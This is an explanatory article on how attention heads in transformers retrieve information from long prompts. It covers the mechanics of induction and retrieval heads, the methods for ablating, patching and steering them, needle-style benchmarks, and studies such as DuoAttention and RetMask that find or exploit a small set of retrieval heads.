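# Reading and Redirecting Attention Heads for Retrieval in Transformers: What the Evidence Shows

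## How an attention head works, and how it can be read or changed

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Almost every such model is a transformer, a design introduced in 2017, and attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information from one token to another. When someone pastes a contract into a prompt and asks for the termination date, attention heads carry the date from its place in the contract to the place where the model is writing its answer.

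A model has hundreds or thousands of heads. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued that fewer than one in twenty of them carry most of the information retrieved from earlier in the text, and named these retrieval heads. Software can record where a head's attention goes, which might show which passage an answer rests on. It can also overwrite the attention while the model runs, which might make the model use a passage it would otherwise neglect. Whether either method works depends on what a head computes.

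### One head, step by step

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer then adds more vectors to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and every component reads from it and adds a result back. Each layer contains a set of attention heads that work in parallel, followed by a feed-forward network that processes each token separately.

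Write $x_i$ for the residual stream of token $i$ at the point where a head reads it. The head multiplies $x_i$ by three matrices, which training has fixed, and gets three shorter vectors:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The query $q_i$ represents the information to retrieve for the current token, the key $k_i$ is what other tokens' queries match against, and the value $v_i$ is the content the head moves if they match. The original transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) had 512 numbers per token in the residual stream and 64 in each head's query, key and value vectors.

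Next, the head compares the current token's query with the key of every token $j$ up to and including the current one. A mask blocks later tokens. The comparison is a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products.

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vector. Long vectors tend to have large dot products, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores were hampering training, hence the division. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are all positive and sum to 1:

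$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The head uses these weights to take a weighted sum of the values, and an output matrix $W_O$ projects the sum back up to the width of the residual stream:

$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O\, r_i, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} h_i$$

Vaswani and colleagues instead wrote this last step as stacking the results of all the heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the two forms are equivalent, and that the additive form shows that the heads in a layer are independent of each other, so it makes sense to speak of one head's contribution.

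After the final layer the model compares the residual stream of the last token with a fixed vector $u_y$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary. The dot product is that token's logit, and one more softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\text{logit}_y = u_y \cdot x_{\text{final}}, \qquad P(y) = \frac{e^{\text{logit}_y}}{\sum_{z} e^{\text{logit}_z}}$$

### Four tokens, with numbers

This example uses invented numbers to follow one head at the second "Ana" in the text "Ana Ruiz met Ana", where the model is about to predict the next token. The query is $(2, 0, 1, 0)$. Keys have four entries, so the head divides each query-key dot product by $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Values can differ in length from keys, and here they have two entries.

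| | Ana | Ruiz | met | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Query · key | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Score (divided by 2) | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| $e^{\text{score}}$ | 1.00 | 20.09 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Attention weight | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Value | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Added to the logit of "Ruiz" | −0.04 | 3.24 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

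Dividing each exponential by their sum, 24.81, gives the weights. The weighted sum of the values is $(1.73, 0.19)$. Its effect on the logit of "Ruiz" depends on the product of the vocabulary vector for "Ruiz" and the output matrix, $u_{\text{Ruiz}}^{\top} W_O$. If that product is $(2, -1)$, the head adds $2 \times 1.73 - 0.19 = 3.27$ to the logit. The bottom row of the table gives each token's contribution to that total.

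Now suppose "Diaz" is the only other candidate, and the rest of the network gives "Diaz" a logit of 2 and "Ruiz" a logit of 0. Suppose also that this head adds nothing to "Diaz". With the head in place, the logits are 3.27 for "Ruiz" and 2 for "Diaz", so "Ruiz" gets a probability of 78%.

Real models also rescale the residual stream before each component reads it, a step called layer normalisation. The arithmetic above leaves it out, as Elhage and colleagues do in most of their equations.

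### Where a head reads and what it writes

Substituting the first set of formulas into the later ones makes the queries, keys and values disappear, and two products of matrices remain:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top} W_K)\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues call the part of the head built on $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads. They call the part built on $W_O W_V$ the OV circuit, which determines what it writes. The two circuits use different matrices, so either can change without the other. If the value of "Ruiz" in the table changes from $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$, the attention weight stays at 0.81 and doesn't reveal the change, but the head now subtracts 1.62 from the logit of "Ruiz" at that position.

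The separation affects how very small models behave. Elhage and colleagues observe that in a model with a single layer of attention, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit can make "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", but what the head then writes depends only on "keep".

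Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, write the contribution of one source token $j$ to the logit of an answer token $y$ as

$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\; u_y^{\top} W_O\, v_j$$

which is the bottom row of the table. Measuring heads in this way is direct logit attribution. The word "direct" matters, because the formula counts only what flows straight from the head to the output. Later layers can also read what the head wrote and transform it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found a head that, when a model was translating, attended to the right word in the other language without always raising the logit of its translation. Their guess was that later layers finished the job.

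### Induction heads

The head in the worked example is a toy version of an induction head, the first copying mechanism in transformers that researchers described in detail. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, and A has just appeared again, an induction head raises the probability of B:

$$[A][B] \ldots [A] \rightarrow [B]$$

The induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, because its query comes from the second "Ana" and has to match "Ruiz", a token that has nothing in common with "Ana". The earlier head attends from each token to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the residual stream at "Ruiz" also contains the information that the previous token was "Ana". The induction head's key for "Ruiz" includes that information, so the query from the second "Ana" matches it. In the table, the 3 at the start of the key for "Ruiz" could represent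 this information. A one-layer model has no earlier head to copy it, and Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in ordinary one-layer models.

An induction head is defined by two behaviours on a repeated block of random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, which is called prefix matching, and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to, which is called copying. Because the tokens are random, the head can't do this just by having learned which words tend to go together.

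Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they define as a model predicting late tokens in a text better than early ones. Their evidence is stronger for small models made only of attention layers, where removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the effect. They did not remove heads from their largest models, of up to 13 billion parameters, and relied mainly on the correlation that the heads and the ability appear in the same short window early in training. They also found heads that pass the strict test on random tokens but can match patterns more loosely too. Given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", one of these heads put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category, even where the words differed.

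Retrieving a fact to answer a question is harder than induction. The contract may say "this agreement ends on 3 May" without ever using the phrase "termination date". Nothing near the end of the prompt then repeats a token that stood just before the date, so an induction head has no A to match. The query has to represent the meaning of the question and the key the meaning of the clause, and earlier layers must have prepared both. Wu and colleagues describe a retrieval head as performing a conditional copy, which depends on what the question asks for. They detect such heads with a retrieval score, roughly the share of an answer's tokens that a head attends to most strongly as the model generates them. The boundary with induction is still blurred, because once a model has copied the first few words of a sentence, those words appear twice in its context, and an induction head could in principle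 supply the rest.

### Reading, removing, replacing and reweighting

Researchers do four things to heads, and the toy head can show each of them.

Reading attention weights means recording $A_{ij}$ during a normal run, which takes little extra compute and doesn't change the model's behavior. In the toy head, the weight on "Ruiz" is 81%. A head can put a large weight on a token but move little content from it. This often happens when nothing in the text matches the head's query, and most of the weight goes to a default token with a small value vector. Elhage and colleagues therefore also plot each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector.

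Ablation removes a head's contribution to see how the model performs without it. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. In the example, this lowers the logit of "Ruiz" from 3.27 to 0 and its probability from 78% to 12%. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing every induction head in models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions on artificial token sequences to chance, while zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect.

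Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average output over a set of texts. If that average added 0.5 to the logit of "Ruiz", the probability would be 18%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly better grounded than zero, since zero is not a special value for the rest of the network. The name covers more than one procedure. Gema and colleagues replace only the head's query with an average query, so the head still writes something, but the prompt's question no longer determines where it reads. A drop after either kind of ablation may not show what the head was for, since other heads can make up for a missing one.

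Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's output with the output that the same component produced on a different prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, uses two prompts and three runs: one run on each prompt, and a third on the target prompt with the borrowed activation in place. Suppose the other prompt is "Ana Diaz met Ana" and the toy head treats both surnames alike. Inserting the head's output from that run subtracts 3.27 from "Ruiz" and adds 3.27 to "Diaz", and the probability of "Ruiz" drops below 1%. The drop is larger than under ablation because the patch adds support for a wrong answer as well as removing support for the right one.

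Heimersheim and Nanda stress that what a patch can reveal depends on the two prompts. Patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" finds the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence finds those that handle the language. What a patch tests also depends on its direction. What they call noising moves an activation from a prompt where the behaviour fails into one where it works, which tests whether the component is necessary. Denoising goes the other way and tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If a behaviour needs two heads at once, noising either one will break it, but denoising only one may restore nothing.

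Reweighting changes the attention weights and leaves the values and the output matrix as they are. Attention steering, which aims to give chosen tokens more influence on a model's output, often works this way. One method is to multiply the weights on chosen tokens and rescale all the weights so that they total 1 again. Adding a constant to the chosen tokens' scores before the softmax has the same effect. For example, adding 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, doubles a token's weight relative to the others. Doing this for "Ruiz" lifts its weight from 0.81 to about 0.90 and its probability from 78% to 83%. The gain is modest because "Ruiz" already had most of the attention. Pushing all of the attention onto "met" would cut the head's contribution to 1. Reweighting can change which tokens a head reads from, but the OV circuit still determines what the head writes from them. Elhage and colleagues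 use a related method for analysis. They record a model's attention patterns in one run and impose them in another, so that they can study what the heads write while keeping fixed where they read from.

### Needle tests and NoLiMa

Researchers need a task that the model can do only by retrieving to find out which heads retrieve. The standard one is the needle test, which hides a short statement (the needle) in a long, irrelevant text (the haystack) and asks a question about it. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) uses a seven-digit "magic number" with a short label as the needle and text from Paul Graham's essays as the haystack. Testers vary the length of the haystack and where the needle sits in it. Wu and colleagues choose needles that are unrelated to the haystack and that the model could not already know, so a correct answer must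 have come from the prompt.

The plain needle-in-a-haystack test is now almost too easy to measure models' ability. *NeedleChain* (2025) reports near-perfect scores on it for all five models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, but the same models did worse on a harder task with texts of only about 500 tokens. The test also has a weakness as a way of finding heads, because the question usually shares words with the needle and the answer can be copied directly from the text. A head that matches and copies words will therefore do well.

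NoLiMa ("No Literal Matching") is a 2025 benchmark that removes the words shared by the question and the needle. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. Each needle pairs a character's name with one fact and, according to *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), supports one-hop or two-hop questions. Asking who has been to Saxony, the state that contains Dresden, would take two hops.

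Non-literal retrieval means answering from the meaning of a passage when copying matched words is not enough. NoLiMa tests a particular form of it, in which the needle contains the name "Yuki" but no word in the question leads to it. A head could copy the name from the needle. Gema and colleagues point out another route, in which a head attends to the landmark and writes the name. This is possible because earlier heads may already have copied "Yuki" into the residual stream at the landmark's position.

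Small models have trouble retrieving information from long contexts. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B answered 36.7% of NoLiMa questions correctly with about 4,000 tokens of context and 17.2% with 32,000. On a more conventional question-answering task in the same comparison, its accuracy fell from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range.

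### Stored keys and values, and heads that share them

A model writes its answer one token at a time. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as new tokens arrive, so the software stores them in a key-value cache and computes only the newest token's vectors at each step. Attention weights depend on the newest query, so the model has to recompute them each time. Someone who changes the attention weights therefore has to intervene at every step, whereas an edit to a cached key or value lasts for the rest of the answer.

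The cache is expensive, because the hardware has to load all of it for every token it generates. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, proposed grouped-query attention to shrink it. The heads of a layer form groups, every head keeps its own query, and all the heads in a group share one set of keys and values. In the notation of *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025), where $g(i)$ is the group that head $i$ belongs to,

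$$\text{head}_i = \text{Attention}\big(Q_i,\; K_{g(i)},\; V_{g(i)}\big)$$

Grouped-query attention with as many groups as heads is ordinary multi-head attention. With a single group, it is multi-query attention, an older and more drastically reduced version. When Ainslie and colleagues tested a large T5 model, an encoder-decoder transformer from Google, using eight groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 seconds to 0.28 and lowered the average benchmark score only from 47.2 to 47.1. *HydraHead* (2026) describes grouped-query attention as the predominant choice in modern language models.

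Sharing keys and values between heads complicates editing a single head. Suppose a layer has 32 heads in 8 groups of four, and each group shares its keys and values. Changing a head's query or attention weights affects only that head, but changing a cached key affects where all four heads in the group attend, and changing a cached value affects the information all four get from that token. Their outputs can still differ, because each head applies its own part of the output matrix to the shared values.

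## The case that a small, fixed set of heads does the retrieving

On this view, any language model that can find a fact in a long prompt relies on a few dozen of its heads to do it. Pretraining determines which heads these are, and later training mostly doesn't change which ones do the retrieving. If so, someone who wants to read or steer these heads can test every head once and then work from a short list.

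### The retrieval score

Wu and colleagues find these heads by looking for copying. They run a needle test and check every head each time the model writes a token. A head gets credit for a token if the token belongs to the needle and if the head's largest attention weight falls on that same token inside the needle. With $g_h$ for the set of tokens credited to head $h$, and $k$ for the needle,

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

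Suppose the needle is "This agreement ends on 3 May 2027 at noon." If each word, number and full stop is one token, the needle has ten tokens. The model repeats the sentence correctly, and one head behaves as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Token being written | Where the head's largest weight falls | Weight | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| This | first token of the prompt | 0.70 | no |
| agreement | agreement | 0.55 | yes |
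| ends | ends | 0.48 | yes |
| on | on | 0.31 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 0.82 | yes |
| May | May | 0.77 | yes |
| 2027 | 2027 | 0.80 | yes |
| at | first token of the prompt | 0.52 | no |
| noon | noon | 0.22 | yes |
| . | noon | 0.40 | no |

The head gets credit for seven of the ten tokens, so it scores 0.7 on this trial. The size of the weight doesn't matter, so "noon" counts at 0.22 because no other token got more. The score also doesn't measure what the head writes, so it can miss heads that retrieve in other ways.

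Each model goes through about 600 trials, which combine three needle-question pairs, 20 context lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and ten needle positions at each length. Wu and colleagues call a head a retrieval head if its average score over all the trials exceeds 0.1. If the head in the table scored 0.7 in 100 trials and zero in the other 500, it would average 0.12 and pass. A head can average 0.1 by copying a tenth of the needle's tokens in every trial or by copying the whole needle in a tenth of the trials.

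Wu and colleagues tested models with 6 to 34 billion parameters from four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen 1.5) and found similar score distributions in all of them. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored exactly zero. Only 3% to 6% passed the threshold, and fewer than 1% scored above 0.5. In Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, 3% to 6% would be roughly 30 to 60 heads.

### What happens without them

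A high score means only that a head attends to the right token at the right moment. To test whether the model depends on these heads, Wu and colleagues masked the highest-scoring ones and compared the damage with that from masking the same number of random heads. In three models, masking the top 50 brought the average needle score below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads lowered it much less.

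The errors changed as more heads were removed. At first the model retrieved only part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park where one should eat it. With more heads removed, it made up a fluent answer such as "go to the beach". Models with every head intact also hallucinated, and when they did, their retrieval heads attended mainly to the first tokens of the prompt.

Needle tests are artificial, so the same group also masked heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct on more ordinary tasks. One was extractive question answering, in which the answer appears in a supplied text. The group used recent news articles, which the model could not have memorised, and GPT-4 wrote the questions. The score was F1, which rises as the model gives more of the correct answer and falls as it adds other text. Another task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with chain-of-thought prompting, in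 which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Test and model | Heads masked | No masking | Retrieval heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle test, Llama-2-7B-80K | 20 | – | 63.6 | 94.7 |
| News questions (F1), Mistral-7B | 50 | 55.7 | 47.5 | 56.7 |
| News questions (F1), Mistral-7B | 100 | 55.7 | 32.3 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K with reasoning, Mistral-7B | 50 | 45.1 | 22.1 | 34.4 |
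| GSM8K with reasoning, Mistral-7B | 100 | 45.1 | 2.0 | 21.3 |

Wu and colleagues report losses of 9.2% and 23.1% on the news questions. These figures match the gaps between the last two columns, so they are F1 points lost relative to random masking. The second loss is about 42% of the random-masking score.

The mathematics results are harder to interpret, because masking 100 random heads also cut accuracy by more than half. Masking retrieval heads still reduced accuracy further, and the mistakes fit the idea that these heads retrieve details from the prompt. One problem asked how far a man runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. With 100 retrieval heads masked, the model invented a schedule of six sessions and answered 360 metres instead of 540.

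Masking did little when the model answered directly, without writing out its reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy stayed between 54.0% and 57.2% whichever heads were masked. This is good evidence that answers from memory do not depend on retrieval heads. The direct-answer results on GSM8K are not good evidence of this, because the intact model solved only 2.5% of the problems, so masking could barely lower its score.

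*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026), a replication, gives the sharpest contrast between retrieval heads and random ones. It used a random five-character passphrase as the needle and a simpler detector, which checks whether a head's largest attention weight falls on the needle at the point where the answer begins. Between 4% and 9% of heads qualified in each of four models. Zeroing all 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B cut accuracy from 100% to 0%, while zeroing 87 random other heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing 58 retrieval heads lowered accuracy only to 58%, so the rest of the model could evidently still retrieve the passphrase. The random control again caused no loss.

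### The same heads after more training

If the set of retrieval heads is fixed, it should survive further training of the base model. Wu and colleagues compared each head's retrieval score in a base model with its score in models derived from it. The correlation was 0.84 between Llama-2-7B and a version trained on longer texts, 0.87 between Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version, and 0.91 between Mistral-7B and Mixtral, a larger model apparently built from it. Between models from different families, every correlation was below 0.05.

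The low figure between families is weak evidence that they retrieve differently, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Head 7 in one family has no reason to do the same job as head 7 in another, even if both families retrieve in the same way. The high figures within families are more informative. They suggest that teaching a model to handle longer texts mostly puts existing heads to use, since Llama-2-7B had them before anyone trained it on long contexts.

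In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) pretrained models of 0.6 billion parameters on texts of 4,096 tokens, then continued training them on texts of 262,144 tokens. Nearly all the retrieval heads present before the second stage remained retrieval heads afterwards. In the design with the narrowest heads, all four remained and three new ones appeared (averages over three runs).

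The study mainly compared a few wide heads with many narrow ones at the same total size. Width is the length of a head's query, key and value vectors. On RULER, a set of 13 long-context tasks that are mostly variants of the needle test, 0.6-billion-parameter models averaged 31.3 out of 100 with heads of width 128 and 41.2 with width 512. The runs varied by several points, but a single comparison at 3 billion parameters gave a similar result, 35.9 against 50.9.

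The number of retrieval heads barely depended on head width. The small models ended with about seven retrieval heads when their heads were narrow and about six when they were wide, although the wide design had only a quarter as many heads. In the layers that can attend to the whole text, retrieval heads therefore made up 7% of heads in the narrow design and about a quarter in the wide one. This suggests that the familiar figure of 5% partly reflects how many heads designers give a model, and that the number of retrieval heads, rather than their share, stays small.

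Widening only the queries and keys raised the RULER score to 37.8, while widening only the values left it at 31.3, so finding the right place appears to be harder than copying the content. Tokui and colleagues also repeated the long-text training with every attention matrix frozen. Models with wide heads still gained 7.4 points, and unfreezing the matrices added only 2.3 more. Most of the improvement therefore came from other parts of the network, such as the feed-forward layers that prepare the heads' input.

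Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025) reached a compatible result in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* by varying the training data. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to answer questions that require combining three facts from a text of 32,000 tokens. They trained some models on real questions and others on artificial ones, the most artificial of which were chains of dictionary look-ups with no natural language. They counted retrieval heads more loosely, including any head with a score above zero.

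Training on real data gave 129 such heads and an F1 of 0.45 on real questions. Training on a realistic artificial dataset gave 112 heads and an F1 of 0.41, and training on the dictionaries gave 74 heads and an F1 of about 0.32. Roughly four-fifths of the heads from artificial training were also among the 129, so training on poorer data mostly produced a subset of the same heads.

However, a model can use the right heads and still perform poorly. On a simpler question-answering task, a model trained on dictionaries had an F1 of 0.48. Zhao and colleagues patched in activations from the model trained on real data, only at the heads both models used for retrieval, and the F1 rose to 0.73. Patching the same number of random heads gave 0.50. The shared heads were evidently the right place to intervene, and artificial training had left them working badly. Zhao and colleagues also found that the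 set of heads depends on the task. Head scores were very similar for the two question-answering tasks (0.84 in Llama 3, where 1 means identical), but much less similar when the model had to match a paraphrased claim to its source.

The set of retrieval heads can change during pretraining, even if it is stable under later training. Bayram examined 45 checkpoints saved while OLMo-2 was pretraining. The number of retrieval heads stayed near 100 until the model had trained on about 2 trillion tokens, then rose to between 300 and 449. Bayram also counts 87 in the finished model, and notes that counts vary with the threshold and the length of the test texts. Such counts are best compared within one experiment.

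### How position encoding affects them

A retrieval head must work whether the needle is 50 tokens back or 50,000, so the way a model represents distance ought to matter. Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of entries in every query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair $i$ turns at the rate

$$\theta^{-2i/d}$$

radians per token, where $d$ is the length of the vector and $\theta$ is a base that the designers choose. Because the query and the key both rotate, their dot product depends on how far apart the two tokens are. Pairs with a small $i$ turn quickly and register small shifts in position. Pairs with a large $i$ turn so slowly that they still give a usable signal over thousands of tokens.

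Bayram found no sign that raising the base stops retrieval heads from forming. Designers usually raise it when they want a model to handle longer texts. Llama-2-7B, with a base of 10,000, has 42 retrieval heads; Llama-3.1-8B, with a base of 500,000, has 47; and Qwen2.5-7B, with a base of 1,000,000, has 59. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the base.

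The causal test is more convincing. Bayram zeroed the slowest-turning entries in each of the 30 strongest retrieval heads in OLMo-2. Zeroing 16 of the 128 entries lowered needle accuracy from 100% to 88.5%, and zeroing 32 lowered it to 17.5%. Accuracy stayed at 98% when 32 random entries were zeroed instead, and at 100% when the 16 slowest entries were zeroed in other heads in the same layers. Zeroing 16 entries in the retrieval heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by only 0.9%.

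In Qwen2.5, the same operation on 16 entries cut accuracy to 31% but raised perplexity by 10%, so the slow entries in that model also serve other purposes. Still, the results are consistent with a specific group of heads doing long-range matching and depending on a specific part of their queries and keys.

Which heads count as retrieval heads depends somewhat on the test used to find them. In Qwen, only 22% of the heads picked by either Bayram's simpler copying test or a stricter one were picked by both. The effect of the slow entries appeared with both sets of heads.

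### Sorting heads by role

*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) grouped attention heads by function, with retrieval heads as one group. It used a method that works backwards through the network from the model's answer, giving each component a share of the credit. In one condition, the prompt contained a passage altered to support a false answer, so the model could give that answer only by reading the passage. In the other, there was no passage and the model answered correctly from memory. A head's score was its average credit in the first condition minus its average in the second.

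The 100 heads with the highest scores are "in-context heads", and the 100 with the lowest are "parametric heads", which draw on knowledge stored in training. Each group is about 10% to 15% of a model's heads. Removing in-context heads from Llama-3.1-8B made answers based on a passage much worse, even on a second dataset that was not used to choose the heads. Removing parametric heads hardly affected those answers. Removing in-context heads also hurt answers from memory, so the separation was not perfect.

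The explanation seems to be that some in-context heads read the question. Kahardipraja and colleagues divided the group further according to which tokens a head drew on. "Task heads" draw on the question and "retrieval heads" on the answer in the passage. They tested each role by intervening:

- For task heads, they recorded outputs while the model read a question about one person, then inserted them while it read another person's biography with no question. Llama-3.1 answered the missing question with a recall of 95%, against 18% when the outputs came from random heads.
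- For retrieval heads, they hid the title of a famous poem in a biography and raised these heads' attention to the title. The model wrote the title out with a recall of 93%, against 16% when they raised the attention of random heads.

In the second experiment, directing the heads to a piece of text was enough to make the model copy it, even though the prompt contained no request for it. Masking can't show this, because it only shows that a model fails without certain heads.

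Retrieval heads can also be used to trace where an answer came from. Kahardipraja and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the heads' outputs to judge whether the first token of an answer came from the passage or from memory. Given one answer of each kind, the classifier would rank them correctly at least 94% of the time in all three models. A weighted combination of the heads' attention then identified the exact source token in 84% to 97% of cases.

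The *Atlas* supports the idea of specialised heads more than it supports the original way of finding them. Removing 20 of its in-context heads did about as much harm as removing 100 heads chosen by attention alone.

### Full memory for some heads, a short memory for the rest

If only some heads look far back, the others don't need to store the whole text. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses this to save memory. Retrieval heads keep the keys and values of every token. All other heads, called streaming heads, keep only those of the first few tokens and the most recent ones. The first tokens have to stay because many heads attend to them by default.

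Their definition of a retrieval head differs from that of Wu and colleagues. A head qualifies if restricting it to the first and most recent tokens significantly changes the model's output, wherever its attention goes. To measure this, they give each head a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that mixes the two kinds of attention:

$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{full attention} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{streaming attention}$$

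All gates start at 1. The model reads a long text containing ten random passkeys of 32 words each and has to recall them. Training adjusts only the gates, both to make them as small as possible and to keep the model's final internal state close to that of the unmodified model during recall. A gate therefore stays high only if lowering it would disturb recall. After 2,000 steps, the heads with the highest gates keep their full memory. In models with grouped-query attention, the heads in a group share keys and values, so one gate covers the whole group.

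Llama-2-7B matched its original needle accuracy when only 25% of its heads kept full memory, and a long-context version of Llama-3-8B did so with 50%, on texts of up to about a million tokens. Memory use fell by a factor of up to 2.55 for Llama 2 and 1.67 for Llama 3, and the models generated text up to 2.18 and 1.50 times as fast, respectively. Scores on short tasks fell only slightly. With half the memory, Llama-3-70B scored 79.35% instead of 79.38% on MMLU, and 47.1% instead of 47.9% on a programming test.

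This is strong practical evidence that heads differ in how far back they need to attend, but 25% and 50% are much larger shares than 5%. Shared keys and values explain only part of the gap. Bayram found that Llama-3.1-8B's 47 retrieval heads fall in key-value groups containing an average of 1.5 retrieval heads each, which makes about 31 of the 256 groups, or 12%. The rest of the gap may be a safety margin, or it may come from heads that use distant text without copying from it.

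### Ten heads in a rebuilt model

Another way to find out how few heads are enough is to replace the rest. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026) replaces them with state-space models, which are recurrent models that compress all earlier text into a fixed-size state. These models take little compute to run but are bad at recovering exact details from that text.

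Bick and colleagues zeroed each head of Llama-3.2-1B in turn and measured the loss on a synthetic task of looking up values in a list. They kept the heads whose removal raised the loss most, replaced all the others with state-space components, and trained the hybrid to imitate the original. With no attention heads, the hybrid reached 49% of the original's average score on five retrieval-heavy benchmarks. With ten heads out of 512, it reached 95%. Thirty more heads added less than half a point. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, the hybrid did as well as the original even with no attention heads. The same method worked for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, where ten heads out of 336 recovered 96%.

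The experiment shows that a model can work with only ten attention heads, but the hybrid had been retrained, so the rest of the network could adapt to the heads that remained. The original Llama may have used more than ten.

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, studied models that combine attention with another kind of component. Retrieval accuracy fell to 0% when they disabled attention but stayed near perfect when they kept only 15% of the attention heads.

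The selection method came from *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025), which ranks heads by disabling them one at a time and describes how pairs of them work together. Given a line such as "scallops:50", a "gather" head collects the line's content at the newline that ends it. An "aggregate" head later compares the newlines and takes the value from the one that matches. This would not raise the aggregate head's retrieval score, because the head attends to the newline and not to "50".

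### Training on what the heads contribute

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used retrieval heads to improve a model. Their method, RetMask, has three steps:

1. Find the retrieval heads with the procedure of Wu and colleagues, and make a copy of the model in which they are masked.
2. Have the intact model and the masked copy answer the same requests, taken from a large collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.
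3. Train the intact model to prefer its own answers to those of the copy, using direct preference optimisation, a standard technique that makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

The two sets of answers should differ mainly in what the retrieval heads contribute, so training pushes the model further toward what those heads contribute. On HELMET, a benchmark covering seven kinds of long-context task, the average score of Llama-3.1-8B at 128,000 tokens rose from 46.40 to 48.68. The largest relative gains came on tasks that require going back to particular passages. Scores rose from 3.09 to 5.25 for writing with citations and from 13.73 to 18.16 for ranking passages by relevance. Results on mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed about the same.

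A control version that masked the same number of other heads reached 47.19, so about a third of the gain came from preferring an intact model to a damaged one, and the remaining 1.5 points depended on which heads were masked. The effect was smaller elsewhere. Qwen3-8B improved from 44.73 to 45.62 at the same length, but masking random heads did slightly better, at 45.86.

Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference to how concentrated retrieval is. In Llama-3.1, 40 heads passed the threshold and few others had substantial scores. In Qwen3, the scores were more spread out, so masking the 79 heads that passed a lower threshold left others that could compensate, and the two sets of answers differed less. The order of gains across their four models broadly fits this explanation, though four models is a small sample.

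After training, the retrieval scores of the masked Llama heads, whose absence had made the rejected answers worse, had risen by 0.051 on average, and those of all other heads by 0.001. This difference emerged even though the training objective only compares answers and has no term for individual heads.

### What "small", "fixed" and "universal" mean

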